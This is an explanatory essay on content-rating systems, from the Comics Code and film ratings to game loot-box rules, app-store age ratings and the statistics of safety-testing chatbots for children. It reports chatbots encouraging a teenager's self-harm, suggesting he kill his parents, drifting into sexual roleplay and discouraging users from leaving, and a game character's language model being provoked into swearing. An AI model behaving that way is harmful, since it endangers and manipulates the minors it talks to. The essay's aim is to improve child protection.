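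The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes several of the cases. Wertham presented a 13-year-old boy, who was in counselling for sexually abusing another boy, as a devoted Batman fan. According to Wertham's notes, the boy preferred Superman, crime comics and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham divided the remarks of Carlisle, a 15-year-old, among five boys of different ages and left out Carlisle's comment that films had taught him about robbery. He also blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old girl he had never met, without mentioning that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home.

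Tilley's discovery does not show that comics were harmless. Carlisle did say that a comic had taught him how to commit burglaries, which is what the rule on criminal methods was meant to prevent. Other critics, including teachers, librarians and juvenile court judges, had campaigned against comics since the 1940s. But the code, which lasted more than fifty years, owed much to case histories that nobody outside Wertham's clinic could check. The last publishers had already dropped the seal by the time Tilley published her article.

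### The parents who rate films

CARA's raters give each film the rating that they believe most American parents would give it, as its website explains. They do not work from a list of forbidden subjects. CARA's chairperson chooses raters who have a child aged between 5 and 15 when they join, and they serve for up to seven years, according to the Motion Picture Association. Because the standard is a prediction of parents' opinions, raters don't have to prove that a scene is harmful, but if parents worry about the wrong things, the ratings will reflect that.

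Brad Bushman, a psychologist at Ohio State University, complained in the university's *Gun Use in PG-13 Movies Has More than Tripled Since 1985* (2013) that sex scenes seem more likely than violence to earn a film an R. Daniel Romer, who worked with him on a study of guns in films, said in a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, "We treat sex as R. We should treat extreme gun violence as R."

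CARA can answer that its raters do what parents want. For CARA's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings*, a polling firm surveyed 1,500 parents of children aged 5 to 16 in the autumn of 2022. Graphic sex scenes ranked first among their concerns about films their children might see, and gun violence ranked eleventh. More parents thought brief nudity was unsuitable for a PG-13 film than thought gun violence was. About four in five had seen no film in the past year that they considered wrongly rated.

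These answers are weaker support than they look. The survey asked parents to judge what suits a PG-13 film based on their experience of that rating. Parents who are used to seeing guns in PG-13 films may have called guns suitable for that reason, so the survey may partly measure what CARA has taught them to expect. The raters and the parents also differ on swearing. CARA normally gives an R to a film that uses the F-word more than once, but the parents were evenly split between PG-13 and R for a film that uses it five times.

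### Ratings creep

If raters follow opinion, a rating's meaning can change while its name stays the same. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health looked for this in films released from 1992 to 2003, as Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* (2004) reported. They compared CARA's ratings with descriptions of the same films from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It, two independent websites that catalogue violence, sex and swearing for parents. They found a trend they called "ratings creep", in which violence had increased significantly in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films.

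They also found that about 79% of the films contained something related to smoking, but CARA had not given smoking as a reason for any rating. It had cited alcohol or drugs for 18% of the films, although 93% showed alcohol, tobacco or other drugs, including 26 of the 51 films rated G. Raters now consider smoking as well.

A later study, *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America’s Rating System* (Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer, 2010), confirmed only part of the creep. It coded 855 of the highest-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 and found that violent films that would once have been rated R were increasingly rated PG-13, but it found no such trend for sex. The two studies measured different things, since the later one looked only at hits and scored how explicit each film was, but both found that PG-13 films had become more violent.

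In *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues sampled 945 films from the 30 biggest hits of each year from 1950 to 2012 and divided them into five-minute segments. For films released since 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, coders who were not told a film's year or rating marked every segment in which somebody fired a gun and hit a person or other living target. R-rated films averaged 2.15 such segments an hour, about one segment in six, and G and PG films averaged 1.26. PG-13 films had none in 1985 and 1986, but from 2009 they had at least as many as R-rated films, and in 2012 they had more. The rise continued up to 2015, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* (2017).

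The sample included 166 PG-13 films, or about six a year, so the figure for any one year is uncertain, but the long rise is more reliable. A stronger objection is that the coders counted a bloodless shooting in a superhero film the same as a gory one in a crime film. Parents in CARA's survey wanted stricter ratings for bloody scenes. Bushman and colleagues worry about the gun itself because people in experiments behaved more aggressively after seeing a weapon. If they are right, a shooting can make viewers more aggressive even without blood.

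Studios have a reason to seek the milder PG-13 rating. Cinemas do not have to turn any child away from a PG-13 film, and such films earned more than half of the revenue of the biggest hits. A studio whose film is close to the line can trim it until it qualifies. The raters who face this pressure serve for at most seven years, so none of them sees much of a trend that lasted nearly thirty years. It is also unclear whether CARA would consider the trend a mistake. If parents have become more tolerant of guns, raters who follow parents' views should become more tolerant too.

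### How game criteria left out the ways games make money

Game ratings at first covered the same subjects as film ratings, namely violence, sex, swearing and drugs, plus gambling. Meanwhile, publishers were earning more and more from sales inside their games. One example is the loot box, which the player pays for without knowing what it contains. The *FIFA* football games have sold random packs of players since 2009, and for years PEGI gave the games a 3, its lowest age rating.

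PEGI introduced a notice about in-game purchases in 2019, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, and later added one about paid random items. Even when games displayed these notices, they did not change the age rating, so a game with pictures and language suitable for 12-year-olds could include a complete loot-box system. The ESRB's purchase notices did not affect its age categories either. PEGI had answered that parents could use console controls to block spending or limit playing time. According to Better Internet for Kids, PEGI acknowledged at its June 2026 meeting that this depends on an active parent, and that many parents worry more about spending and screen time than about content.

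The results could be odd. PEGI rated *Balatro*, a card game based on poker hands, 18 because it resembled gambling, although players cannot bet or win real money in it. At the same time, a football game rated 3 let children buy random packs with real money. The USK rated *Balatro* 12, according to GamesMarket's *USK annual statistics*, and PEGI lowered its rating to 12 in February 2025 after the publisher appealed.

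The German criteria changed first, in response to parliament's 2021 reform of the Youth Protection Act. The USK began to count online risks in its age ratings on 1 January 2023, as described in GamesIndustry.biz's *USK adds loot boxes and online risks to age ratings*. An advisory board of 15 members draws up the criteria and revises them at least every two years. The board includes federal and state officials, youth organisations, churches, child protection experts and the games industry. According to Steininger, in *Use risks anchored*, the version in force since January 2025 covers seven risks, including chat, purchases, gambling-like features, excessive use, advertising and the transfer of data to other companies.

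Elisabeth Secker, the USK's managing director, said in a statement quoted by Bird & Bird that at least one of the new criteria applied to about 30% of the games submitted. About a third of those received a higher age rating as a result, or about one game in ten (roughly 150 of the 1,515 that the USK tested in 2024). For 2023, game's *Entertainment Software Self-Regulation Body* reports that about 30% of the tested games with online functions got a higher rating. The two figures are compatible if roughly a third of tested games have online functions. Either way, the criteria changed a substantial number of labels, though the figures do not cover the million or so ratings that the USK issued through the IARC questionnaire in 2024.

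### PEGI's rules of June 2026

PEGI announced similar rules on 12 March 2026 and has applied them to new submissions since June. A European Parliament committee had called in October 2025 for a ban on loot boxes in games that minors can play, and the European Commission was preparing a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, that might include one. Bird & Bird described PEGI's change as an attempt to get ahead of legislation, and another law firm, Reed Smith (2026), also suggested the connection. Under the economic model of voluntary codes, an industry is likely to offer more when it faces the threat of legislation.

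Games with paid random items now get a rating of at least 16. The rule covers any purchase in which players do not know exactly what they will receive, such as a loot box, card pack or prize-wheel spin, even if the item only changes how a character looks. Social casino games, which imitate slot machines and similar gambling, can get an 18.

PEGI gives a minimum rating of 12 to games with offers limited in time or quantity, such as a sale with a countdown timer, because it considers pressure to pay unacceptable for younger children. The minimum falls to 7 if spending is off by default and a parent has to turn it on. Games that require tradable tokens recorded on a blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrency, get an 18. Their publishers did not object, since they were not selling to children.

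PEGI found it harder to write rules about features that encourage players to return to a game. The officials at the June meeting said that "addictive" could mean that a player has a problem or simply loves the game, so they avoided the word and looked for particular features. A game that rewards players for coming back each day gets at least a 7, on the reasoning that a daily quest is much like a television episode that ends on a cliffhanger. If staying away can make players lose something they have already earned, the minimum is 12, because younger children may experience the loss as a punishment they do not understand.

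Under the last rule, a game gets an 18 if its chat is entirely unrestricted, with no way to block or report other players. PEGI's director, Dirk Bosmans, said that console makers would probably reject such a game and that it would probably also break Britain's Online Safety Act. PEGI expects few games to get an 18 this way, so the rule mainly repeats a requirement that companies already face.

The evidence for the loot-box rule is thin, and PEGI was open about this. According to the notes of the June meeting, academics had pointed out that there was "no hard evidence" that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, but PEGI's advisers still settled on 16. Surveys do find that people with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes, although such people may simply be drawn to them. Caution is defensible here because a label restricts less than a ban, and PEGI does not have to meet the standard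 of proof that California's game law failed to meet in *Brown*. The choice of 16 over 12 or 18 is still a judgement, and PEGI would need to revisit it if better research appeared.

The lower rating for safer defaults has had little effect so far. Germany has offered the same option under its own rules, and studios used it for only one game in two years, according to the notes. PEGI gave no explanation, but a likely one is that studios would lose more from switching off purchases than they would gain from a lower age rating, such as a 7, especially if the game already sells well to teenagers.

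In October 2026 PEGI also began applying the loot-box rule to older games. Digital-only games with paid random items that were rated 3, 7 or 12 are moving to 16. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) lists the first ones, which also include *Mario Kart Tour* and *Pokémon Trading Card Game Pocket*. PEGI could find these games because it had recorded which ones sold random items. It had not recorded which games pressure players to return, so it cannot re-rate those in the same way. According to PEGI (2026), the new criteria are also being added to the IARC questionnaire in stages, and until that is complete PEGI's administrators may manually update the ratings of games submitted through it.

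### An illustration: interactive-risk criteria for a chatbot

Chatbots have similar features. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists those typical of companion products: a consistent personality, expressions of affection, memory of personal details, and in some cases romance, sex and messages that the chatbot sends first. The paper distinguishes rules that block harmful content from "relational" rules, which deal with the relationship between user and chatbot, and argues that regulation needs both. PEGI's rules on spending and returning to play are closer to relational rules.

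The table shows what PEGI's method might produce for a chatbot. The criteria are hypothetical, and the ages follow PEGI's by analogy because no research supports one age over another.

| Feature | Illustrative minimum age | What inspection could settle | What only testing could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | 12 if the chatbot keeps personal details between conversations; 7 if memory is off until a parent turns it on | Whether the product has a memory, and its default setting | Whether details return after the user deletes them |
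| Claims of feeling | 12 if the chatbot tells users that it loves, misses or needs them | Whether the company's instructions ask for such claims | How often the chatbot makes them without instructions |
| Romantic roleplay | 16, or 18 if it becomes sexual | Whether the company offers romantic characters or modes | Whether other characters refuse or play along |
| Messages that discourage leaving | 12 | Scheduled notifications and fixed text | Replies to a user who says goodbye |
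| User-made characters | 16, or 18 if users cannot report or block them | Whether there are reporting tools and a review before publication | Whether the review catches harmful characters |
| Crisis response | 18 if there is no working procedure for users at risk of suicide | Whether a written procedure exists | Whether the chatbot follows it, including late in a long conversation |

The third column covers features that someone at the company built or wrote. A chatbot's memory is a store of data with a setting that controls it, and an examiner can inspect both, much as a game rater can check whether a game's shop sells loot boxes. An examiner can also inspect a notification telling a child that a character is lonely, if an employee wrote the text and set the time for sending it.

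Because no employee writes a chatbot's replies, inspection can prove that the product breaks a rule but not that it follows one. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a devoted girlfriend, an examiner needs no further evidence. But a model prompted to be a patient homework tutor may still tell a lonely 13-year-old that it cares about her and would miss her. To find out, somebody has to hold many such conversations and count how often it says such things. The rule would also need a threshold, because a chatbot that discourages users from leaving after one goodbye in a thousand differs from one that does so after half of them. Game raters never needed such a threshold, because a game either sells loot boxes or doesn't.

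Precise wording would help with both kinds of check. PEGI replaced "addictive" with the loss of something already earned, which two examiners can recognise without agreeing on what addiction is. Testers could similarly check whether a chatbot responds to a goodbye by expressing hurt, asking the user to stay or offering a reason to continue. They could apply that criterion more consistently than the phrase "excessively sycophantic" in California's SB 1119.

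Criteria based on features would also avoid the argument over which products count as companions. A general-purpose assistant with a memory and an affectionate manner would get the same rating as an app sold for romance, which matters because teenagers use both for company. But memory is now common in ordinary assistants, and if almost every chatbot got a 12 for it, parents would learn little from the label about how products differ. The USK's examiners partly avoided this problem by raising the age for only about a third of the games in which they found a risk.

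Some of the illustrative age ratings would be more lenient than the law. A chatbot that discourages users from leaving would be rated 12, in line with PEGI's rule on lost rewards, but Washington and Connecticut have passed laws that restrict such tactics. In California, SB 243 already requires companion chatbots to have a crisis procedure, so an 18 rating for lacking one would mostly give a second reason to comply, as PEGI's rule on unrestricted chat does.

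The evidence of harm is uncertain here as well. Fraser and colleagues treat the known deaths and breakdowns as warnings of how serious harm could plausibly happen, but accept that these cases do not show that chatbots generally cause such outcomes. They also cite research in which users often had companion chatbots alongside human relationships, not in place of them. A rating body could act on this much evidence, as PEGI did, if it published its reasons and let other researchers examine the cases it relied on, which Wertham's readers could not do.

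Chatbot standards could drift the way film ratings did. If a panel of parents decided what most parents would accept, its view of a chatbot that says "I missed you" would probably soften as families got used to hearing it. A rule about a specific feature, such as whether a product stores personal details, is steadier because it will mean the same in ten years. But companies can redesign a product to escape a specific rule. In 2019 the maker of *Fortnite* changed the loot boxes in one mode of the game so that players could see the contents before paying, and under PEGI's definition such a purchase is not random. A chatbot company could similarly replace a plea to stay with an interesting question that also keeps the user talking.

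Fraser and colleagues conclude that lists of specific risks will never be enough, partly because the companies have so much more power than their users. They recommend adding a general duty of care, which would also cover unforeseen tactics. Such a duty is open to ITIF's complaint that nobody can say in advance what it requires. The Comics Code's clause on "spirit and intent" likewise covered whatever the drafters had forgotten, but it had the same fault, and the administrators' reading of it kept the seal off a story that warned children about drugs.

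## How a work is examined before it is released

A criterion affects a rating only if somebody checks the product for it, and the newer systems check much less than the older ones did.

### Comics pages and finished films

Comics publishers sent the artwork for each issue, including the advertisements, to the code's office in New York before printing. Reviewers marked the drawings and dialogue that broke the code and withheld the seal until the publisher changed them. Charles Murphy, the magistrate in charge, announced at the end of 1954 that in about two months his staff had rejected 126 stories and demanded changes to 5,656 drawings. Most comics had about 32 pages, so one person could read an issue closely in an hour or two.

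The reviewers saw everything, so their mistakes were errors of judgement. The best-known case is "Judgment Day", a science-fiction story from EC Comics in which an astronaut refuses to admit a planet of robots to a galactic republic because the orange robots discriminate against the blue ones. The last panel shows that the astronaut is black. According to EC's editor, Al Feldstein, Murphy objected to the astronaut being black, although no rule in the code forbade it. EC's publisher threatened to make the objection public and printed the story unchanged.

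CARA's raters also watch the whole film. Each writes down a rating, and then they discuss it and vote. CARA has rated about 600 films a year on average since 1968, or two or three each working day, which is few enough for it to still work this way.

A company that dislikes its rating can re-edit the film and submit it again, or it can appeal to a board drawn largely from studios and cinema companies. The board can overturn a rating by a two-thirds vote, according to Kotaku's *How Game and Movie Ratings Work*. In 2012 the distributor of *Bully*, a documentary about American schoolchildren, appealed against the film's R rating for swearing and lost by one vote. Both sides knew which words were in dispute. The distributor released the film unrated, then cut some of the swearing and got a PG-13. The raters do not see material added afterwards, such as extra scenes in an unrated home-video version.

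### Boxed games

The publisher of a boxed game sends the ESRB a questionnaire and a video, according to ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The questionnaire covers violence, sex, language and gambling, as well as context, rewards and how much the player controls. The video must show typical play and the most extreme content. Since the discovery of the hidden scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, publishers have also had to disclose relevant content that is on the disc but locked.

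For *Part 6*, a chapter of an oral history that the ESRB commissioned, Harris (2020) interviewed two managers about what happens next. Staff check that the video and the written answers match. At least three raters then watch the footage without talking to each other, and each records a provisional rating. Bill Garrity, who ran the ratings department, explained that raters who voted only after a discussion would be tempted to go along with their colleagues. The raters then discuss the game and rate it again, and one of them presents the result to Garrity and to a colleague who compares it with past decisions. If the ESRB has always given a Teen rating to Second World War shooters with little blood, raters who want a Mature rating for a new one have to explain why. The managers can overrule the raters but rarely do.

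The ESRB had two full-time raters and about five part-time ones in early 2020. Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated*, which describes an earlier period, reports six raters, who could rate 150 games a month before the holidays. At three raters per game, each rater would have seen 75 games a month, or three or four each working day, and could have spent little more than two hours on each.

The ESRB does not have its raters play games, and one reason it gives is that a game can take 50 hours to finish. Testers usually play a boxed game for only four or five hours, after its release, so the ESRB may miss anything the publisher leaves out of its submission, by mistake or on purpose. PEGI relies less on the publisher. Examiners at its two partner organisations, NICAM in the Netherlands and the Games Rating Authority in Britain, play games before issuing a final rating, according to Better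 Internet for Kids.

### Apps and the growth in volume

In April 2011 the ESRB stopped using raters and videos for games sold only as downloads. Publishers instead filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire, and software checked the answers. Game Informer's *ESRB Starts Auto-Rating Downloadable Games* (2011) attributed the change to the number of new games on the Xbox, PlayStation and Wii download services. The IARC questionnaire works the same way, although the ESRB can test a product after its release and correct the rating.

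PEGI went from issuing about 1,500 licences a year to issuing about 1,500 a day, which shows how little choice the rating bodies had about how to examine games. The old rate meant about six games each working day. At the new rate, playing each game for five hours would take more than 900 people working eight-hour days. *Fortnite* alone now hosts tens of thousands of games, according to Better Internet for Kids. Roblox, a similar platform, was due to adopt the IARC system so that ratings would appear on its individual games.

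The app stores face similar numbers. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) gives averages of 1,863 new apps a day for Apple's store and 1,617 for Google Play. Google asks developers IARC questions on subjects ranging from sexual material and Nazi symbols to digital purchases and online interaction, according to its *Ratings questionnaire help*.

Apple asks developers how often each type of content appears in an app and computes an age rating from the answers. A developer can raise that rating but not lower it, and must raise it if the app's own terms of use set a higher minimum age, according to Apple's *Set an app age rating*. Apple's staff also review apps before they go on sale, although the age rating still begins with what the developer reports. The company stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems in the past year, according to its bulletin *Siri AI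 is now open to all developers*.

### How accurate the labels are

For *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (2004), Kevin Haninger and Kimberly Thompson of Harvard played a random sample of 81 of the 396 mainstream Teen-rated games available in April 2001. They played each game for at least an hour and compared what they saw with the ESRB's descriptors on the box. In 39 of the games, or 48%, they found content that could have had a descriptor but did not. Violence was rarely the problem, since 94% of the 396 games already carried a label for it, according to CBS News' *Video Game Ratings Under Scrutiny*. Jenkins (2004) reported in *Game Content Ratings Criticized* that the missing descriptors were for things like profanity and sexual themes.

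Thompson and two colleagues repeated the exercise with a random quarter of the 147 Mature-rated games for then-current consoles (Harvard Gazette, 2006). They found content not listed on the box in 29 games, about four in five. HealthDay's *Video Games Labels May Omit Some Violent Content* reported 45 examples in total.

These figures do not mean that half of Teen games and most Mature games had the wrong age rating. The ESRB does not intend its descriptors as a complete list of a game's content, and it chooses them with the age category in mind. A Mature game full of shootings may not need a separate warning about beer, which could explain why the researchers found more omissions in Mature games. But they played for only an hour or so and must have missed some content, since in seven of the Teen games they never came across something that the box warned about. The studies suggest that parents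 can usually trust a descriptor but can't treat a missing one as a sign that the content is absent.

Loot boxes are a cleaner test because deciding whether a game contains them takes little judgement. The ESRB and PEGI have had a label for games that contain them since 2020, and IARC later adopted it. Leon Xiao, who studies loot box regulation, checked how the label was used in research published in 2023. Of the games that either the ESRB or PEGI had labelled, 60.6% had no such label from the other body, or 16.1% by a method he considered fairer to them. On Google Play, where the labels depend on developers' answers, 71% of popular games known to contain loot boxes did not have the label. Some of those games were older than the label, which explains part of the gap, but parents looking at the store page still would not see a label.

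The two sets of results come from different kinds of test, so they do not show exactly how much accuracy a rating body loses by giving up examiners. Xiao's comparison of the ESRB and PEGI also shows that bodies with examiners make mistakes. But most of the games in the Google Play results lacked the label, which is hard to excuse as a difference of opinion because each developer knew whether its game sold loot boxes.

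Ratings for the same app can also differ between stores. Denipitiyage and colleagues cite earlier research that found inconsistencies between rating agencies in 19.25% of cases. Their own example is *The Sims FreePlay*, a mobile game rated R18+ on Google Play in Australia and 15+ in Apple's store, with identical screenshots. Google's listing gave simulated gambling and purchases as the reasons, while Apple's listed sexual content, alcohol and tobacco. The developer could have answered both stores' questionnaires truthfully, since they contain different questions and weigh the answers differently.

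Denipitiyage and colleagues trained an AI model, QwenSafe, to check such declarations automatically. They trained it on app descriptions, screenshots and the definitions of 12 Apple content descriptors, and it judges whether each descriptor applies to an app. Its recall, meaning the share of apps with a given type of content that it correctly identified, was more than double that of the model it was built from. But its recall was only 2.1% better than that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, so a store might not need a specialised one.

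A tool like this could compare thousands of declarations a day with the apps' store pages and send the suspicious ones to a human. However, developers also choose the screenshots and write the descriptions on those pages. A violent game's screenshots probably show some violence, because violence helps sell the game. A chatbot's screenshots may show only a greeting and an empty text box, even if the chatbot would engage a child in sexual roleplay.

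### How Character.AI passed a family's filter

In April 2023 a 15-year-old boy in Texas, whom court papers call J.F., downloaded Character.AI to his phone. His parents did not allow social media and limited his screen time. They had set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+, so he could install it without asking them. His mother found the app that November, after searching his phone more than once to find out why he had become withdrawn and violent.

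A.F. told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the chatbots had exposed her son to sexual exploitation and encouraged him to harm himself (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). She said one had suggested that it was understandable for children to kill their parents over limits on screen time. In her lawsuit, she blames the app for his breakdown, a claim that a rating cannot prove or disprove. But the parents had used the filter available to them, and it let the app through because of the rating.

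Under Apple's older definitions, which its *Age ratings values and definitions* still lists for phones with earlier software, an app with "infrequent or mild" sexual content or realistic violence could be rated 12+. If either was "frequent or intense", the rating rose to 17+. To get a 12+ rating, Character.AI must have reported that such content was infrequent or mild at most.

This answer may have been careless or dishonest, but the question did not suit a chatbot. A game developer can count the sex scenes in a game. If one in a thousand of a chatbot's replies is sexual, its developer might reasonably call that infrequent. But those replies could be concentrated in a few conversations, and a teenager who spends every evening with a romantic character might see little else. Apple's question did not specify whether to count replies, users or characters.

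Character.AI's rating went up to 17+ in July 2024, more than a year after J.F. installed the app. If it had been rated 17+ from the start, his parents' filter would have blocked the download, though he could still have tried the website, which had no store rating. The company later announced a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, to take effect by 25 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025).

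*Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025*, from the Social Media Victims Law Center, describes a suit in which a girl and her mother accuse Google of fraudulent Play Store ratings for Character.AI. The law centre represents families in such cases. Dawn Hawkins, who chairs the Digital Childhood Alliance, a campaign group, told the Senate that chatbot ratings were "inconsistent and misleading" and that some were as low as 9+. In her statement, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2026), she supports a bill that would require accurate ratings but does not say how many apps were wrongly rated.

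### What Apple now asks about chatbots

In July 2025, Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+ (MacRumors, *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*, 2025). It assigned new ratings to existing apps from the answers that developers had already given, so an app with a wrong answer could still get a wrong rating. Developers had until 31 January 2026 to answer additional questions. According to 9to5Mac, Apple told them to include "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when estimating how often sensitive content appears. That makes it harder to leave a chatbot out of the answers, but it doesn't settle what counts as "often" for a chatbot.

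Apple added a more useful question on 16 November 2026. Developers must now declare whether an app has dating features or a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. If it does, the app is rated 18+. Apple's definition of a virtual companion covers a persistent character or conversational companion, "whether scripted or generated". Developers must answer the question for all apps by 12 January 2027.

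The question about companions concerns a feature, as PEGI's newer criteria do, and has no separate levels for frequent and infrequent romance. The maker of an AI girlfriend can hardly answer no. The decision is harder for a company whose general-purpose assistant sometimes plays along when a user flirts. The company has to decide whether that makes the assistant a companion, and if it honestly answered yes, it would lose every user under 18 whose parents rely on the filter.

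Apple's other questions do not cover much of what worries child-safety groups about chatbots. No descriptor covers a chatbot that remembers personal details, claims to miss the user or discourages the user from leaving. The messaging and chat category is for users who talk to one another, and even a 4+ app can have it. A chatbot that told a lonely eight-year-old it was her only real friend could therefore get a 4+ rating if it avoided romance, swearing and the other listed subjects. Apple also rates loot boxes more leniently than PEGI does, allowing them at 9+ in most countries, while PEGI rates them 16.

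Review before release can also miss changes made afterwards. Apple revised its rules in autumn 2026 to make clear that it can remove apps whose developers misrepresent them during review and add features later. The revision was aimed mainly at apps that seem harmless during review but generate fake nude pictures of real people once approved. A chatbot company that replaces its model may not be hiding anything, and it is unclear whether Apple would treat the new model's behaviour as a new feature.

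### Content that no examiner could see

Once people could play games online, the ESRB faced a version of this problem. It could rate a game's levels and script but not what strangers would say to each other while playing. Since 1997 it has printed a notice about this on the label. The first version warned that the game experience might change during online play, and a later one read "Online Interactions Not Rated by the ESRB". The notice means that the rating does not cover players' conversations or the things they make, such as new maps.

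For most games this is a sensible compromise, because the publisher still supplies the story, weapons and characters, and raters can examine them. The notice also separates the publisher's work from other people's. A studio does not write the insults that players shout at each other, although it can provide tools to block or report them. PEGI's rule on unrestricted chat now takes those tools into account.

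The same exemption would remove nearly everything from a chatbot's rating. On Character.AI, raters would be left with the menus, the subscription page and the tools for reporting a character. Users write most of the characters' descriptions and opening lines, so those would be exempt, as would the replies, which are the reason people open the app. Parents would learn almost nothing about what their child might encounter from a label that read "7+, interactions not rated", and many would probably notice only the age.

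A chatbot company also has a weaker claim to the exemption than a game publisher. When J.F. received a message on Character.AI, it came from the company's own model, not from another user. A.F. likewise argues in her complaint that the app does not work by exchanging content from third parties. The company could truthfully answer that users create most of the characters and steer the conversations. That may matter when a court assigns blame, but it is a poor reason to leave the model's replies out of a rating meant to inform parents.

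Games are starting to raise the same difficulty. In May 2025 *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader who talked with players through a language model, and some players quickly got him to swear. Epic Games, the publisher, said it had fixed the problem within half an hour. The character was part of the game, like anything else a rater would examine, but his lines did not exist until a player spoke to him. A notice about talk between players was not written to cover such a character.

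Parents cannot easily fill this gap by trying a chatbot themselves. Burtell and Thayer (2026) point out in *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, that a mother may have an ordinary conversation with a chatbot while her child has a very different one. They want a law requiring companies to report quarterly the risks to minors they have found, the safeguards they use and how well they work. OpenAI showed that a company can collect such figures when it estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week express suicidal intent, although it did not say how many were minors.

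Figures like these would give a rating body better evidence than a developer's guess about what is "infrequent". They would also cover long conversations and unusual users that an examiner might never think to simulate. But a company can only collect them once people are using the product, so for a rating at launch, somebody would have to hold test conversations with the chatbot beforehand.

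## How to test a product that answers each user differently

Even if a chatbot behaves well in every test conversation, the next user will get different replies, so the examiner can only state how often it fails under the conditions of the test. The examiner has to specify the product version, the user's age on the account, the account settings, the kind of conversation and the failure. A rating might read: "When a user with a 13-year-old's account and default settings mentions suicidal thoughts, this version fails to offer crisis help at most 5% of the time."

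### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the share of conversations in which a chatbot fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)^n. A chatbot that fails 10% of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about 35% of the time, so ten passes prove little. Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, which here means ruling out any failure rate that would produce n straight passes less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Unless n is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

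The table applies this formula. Its last column assumes, hypothetically, that children hold 10 million conversations a day with the chatbot.

| Tests passed with no failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures a day could be as many as |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 500,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 7,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Running 4,000 tests would take a team weeks, and even if the product passed every one, it could still fail up to 7,500 times a day. The true number might be zero, but 4,000 tests are too few to tell.

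An examiner needs 59 passes without a failure to support a claim that a chatbot passes at least 95% of the time, because a chatbot with a 95% pass rate would have just under a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests (0.95^59). If the chatbot fails one test, the examiner needs 93 tests in total. A chatbot that passes 57 of 60 tests has scored 95%, but its true pass rate could be as low as about 88%.

Each kind of failure needs its own set of tests, so the number of tests grows quickly. KORA, an open benchmark for the safety of children who use AI, tests 11 consumer apps with four conversations for each of 26 risks, or 104 per app. Four conversations can expose a bad app, but they cannot show that an app is safe, because one that passed all four on a risk could still fail on that risk more than half of the time.

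Low failure rates also add up for a single user. If a child has 300 conversations a year with a chatbot that fails in 0.1% of them, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. How much that matters depends on the failure, which could be a stray swear word or encouragement to self-harm.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that testers draw at random from children's real conversations. In practice they write prompts about suicide, drugs or sex, because random homework questions would waste most of their time. A chatbot that fails on a quarter of those prompts does not necessarily fail in a quarter of children's conversations. It might not even fail in a quarter of real crises, since teenagers may only hint at things that a tester spells out. The tests also aren't independent if a tester sends the same prompt 59 times, which shows only how the chatbot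 handles that prompt.

Failures also cluster. Imagine 1,000 users who each have 300 conversations, with 300 failures among them, again an average of 0.1%. If the failures fall at random, about 260 users meet at least one. If they all happen to ten troubled users who talk to the chatbot for hours every night, those ten see an average of 30 each and the other 990 see none. Testers who imitated ordinary users could hold thousands of conversations with this chatbot without seeing a failure. Clusters are likely in long conversations. In an earlier assessment of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media warned that AI "becomes less safe during extended conversations".

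A test on a fresh account may also fail to show how the product treats a child who has confided in it for a year. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. The posters described characters that drifted into unwanted romance, and guilt or grief over a companion they knew to be artificial. People who post about such things are not typical users, so the posts cannot show how common these problems are. But problems like these can take weeks to develop, and a one-session test would miss them.

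Finally, a clean test record applies only to the model tested, so the count of passes restarts at zero if the company replaces the model.

### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, not a separate app or model. The Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since 13 July, so it could run the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, draws on more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each round of testing. It rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and recommends that OpenAI keep teenagers off the product until it is safe.

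The rating follows the rules in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Staff and outside experts judge a product against eight principles, such as supporting human connection and using data responsibly. They also test for "red lines", which are failures that could cause extreme and often irreversible damage. The five current red lines are facilitating suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation, access to dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of delusions. The product must recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

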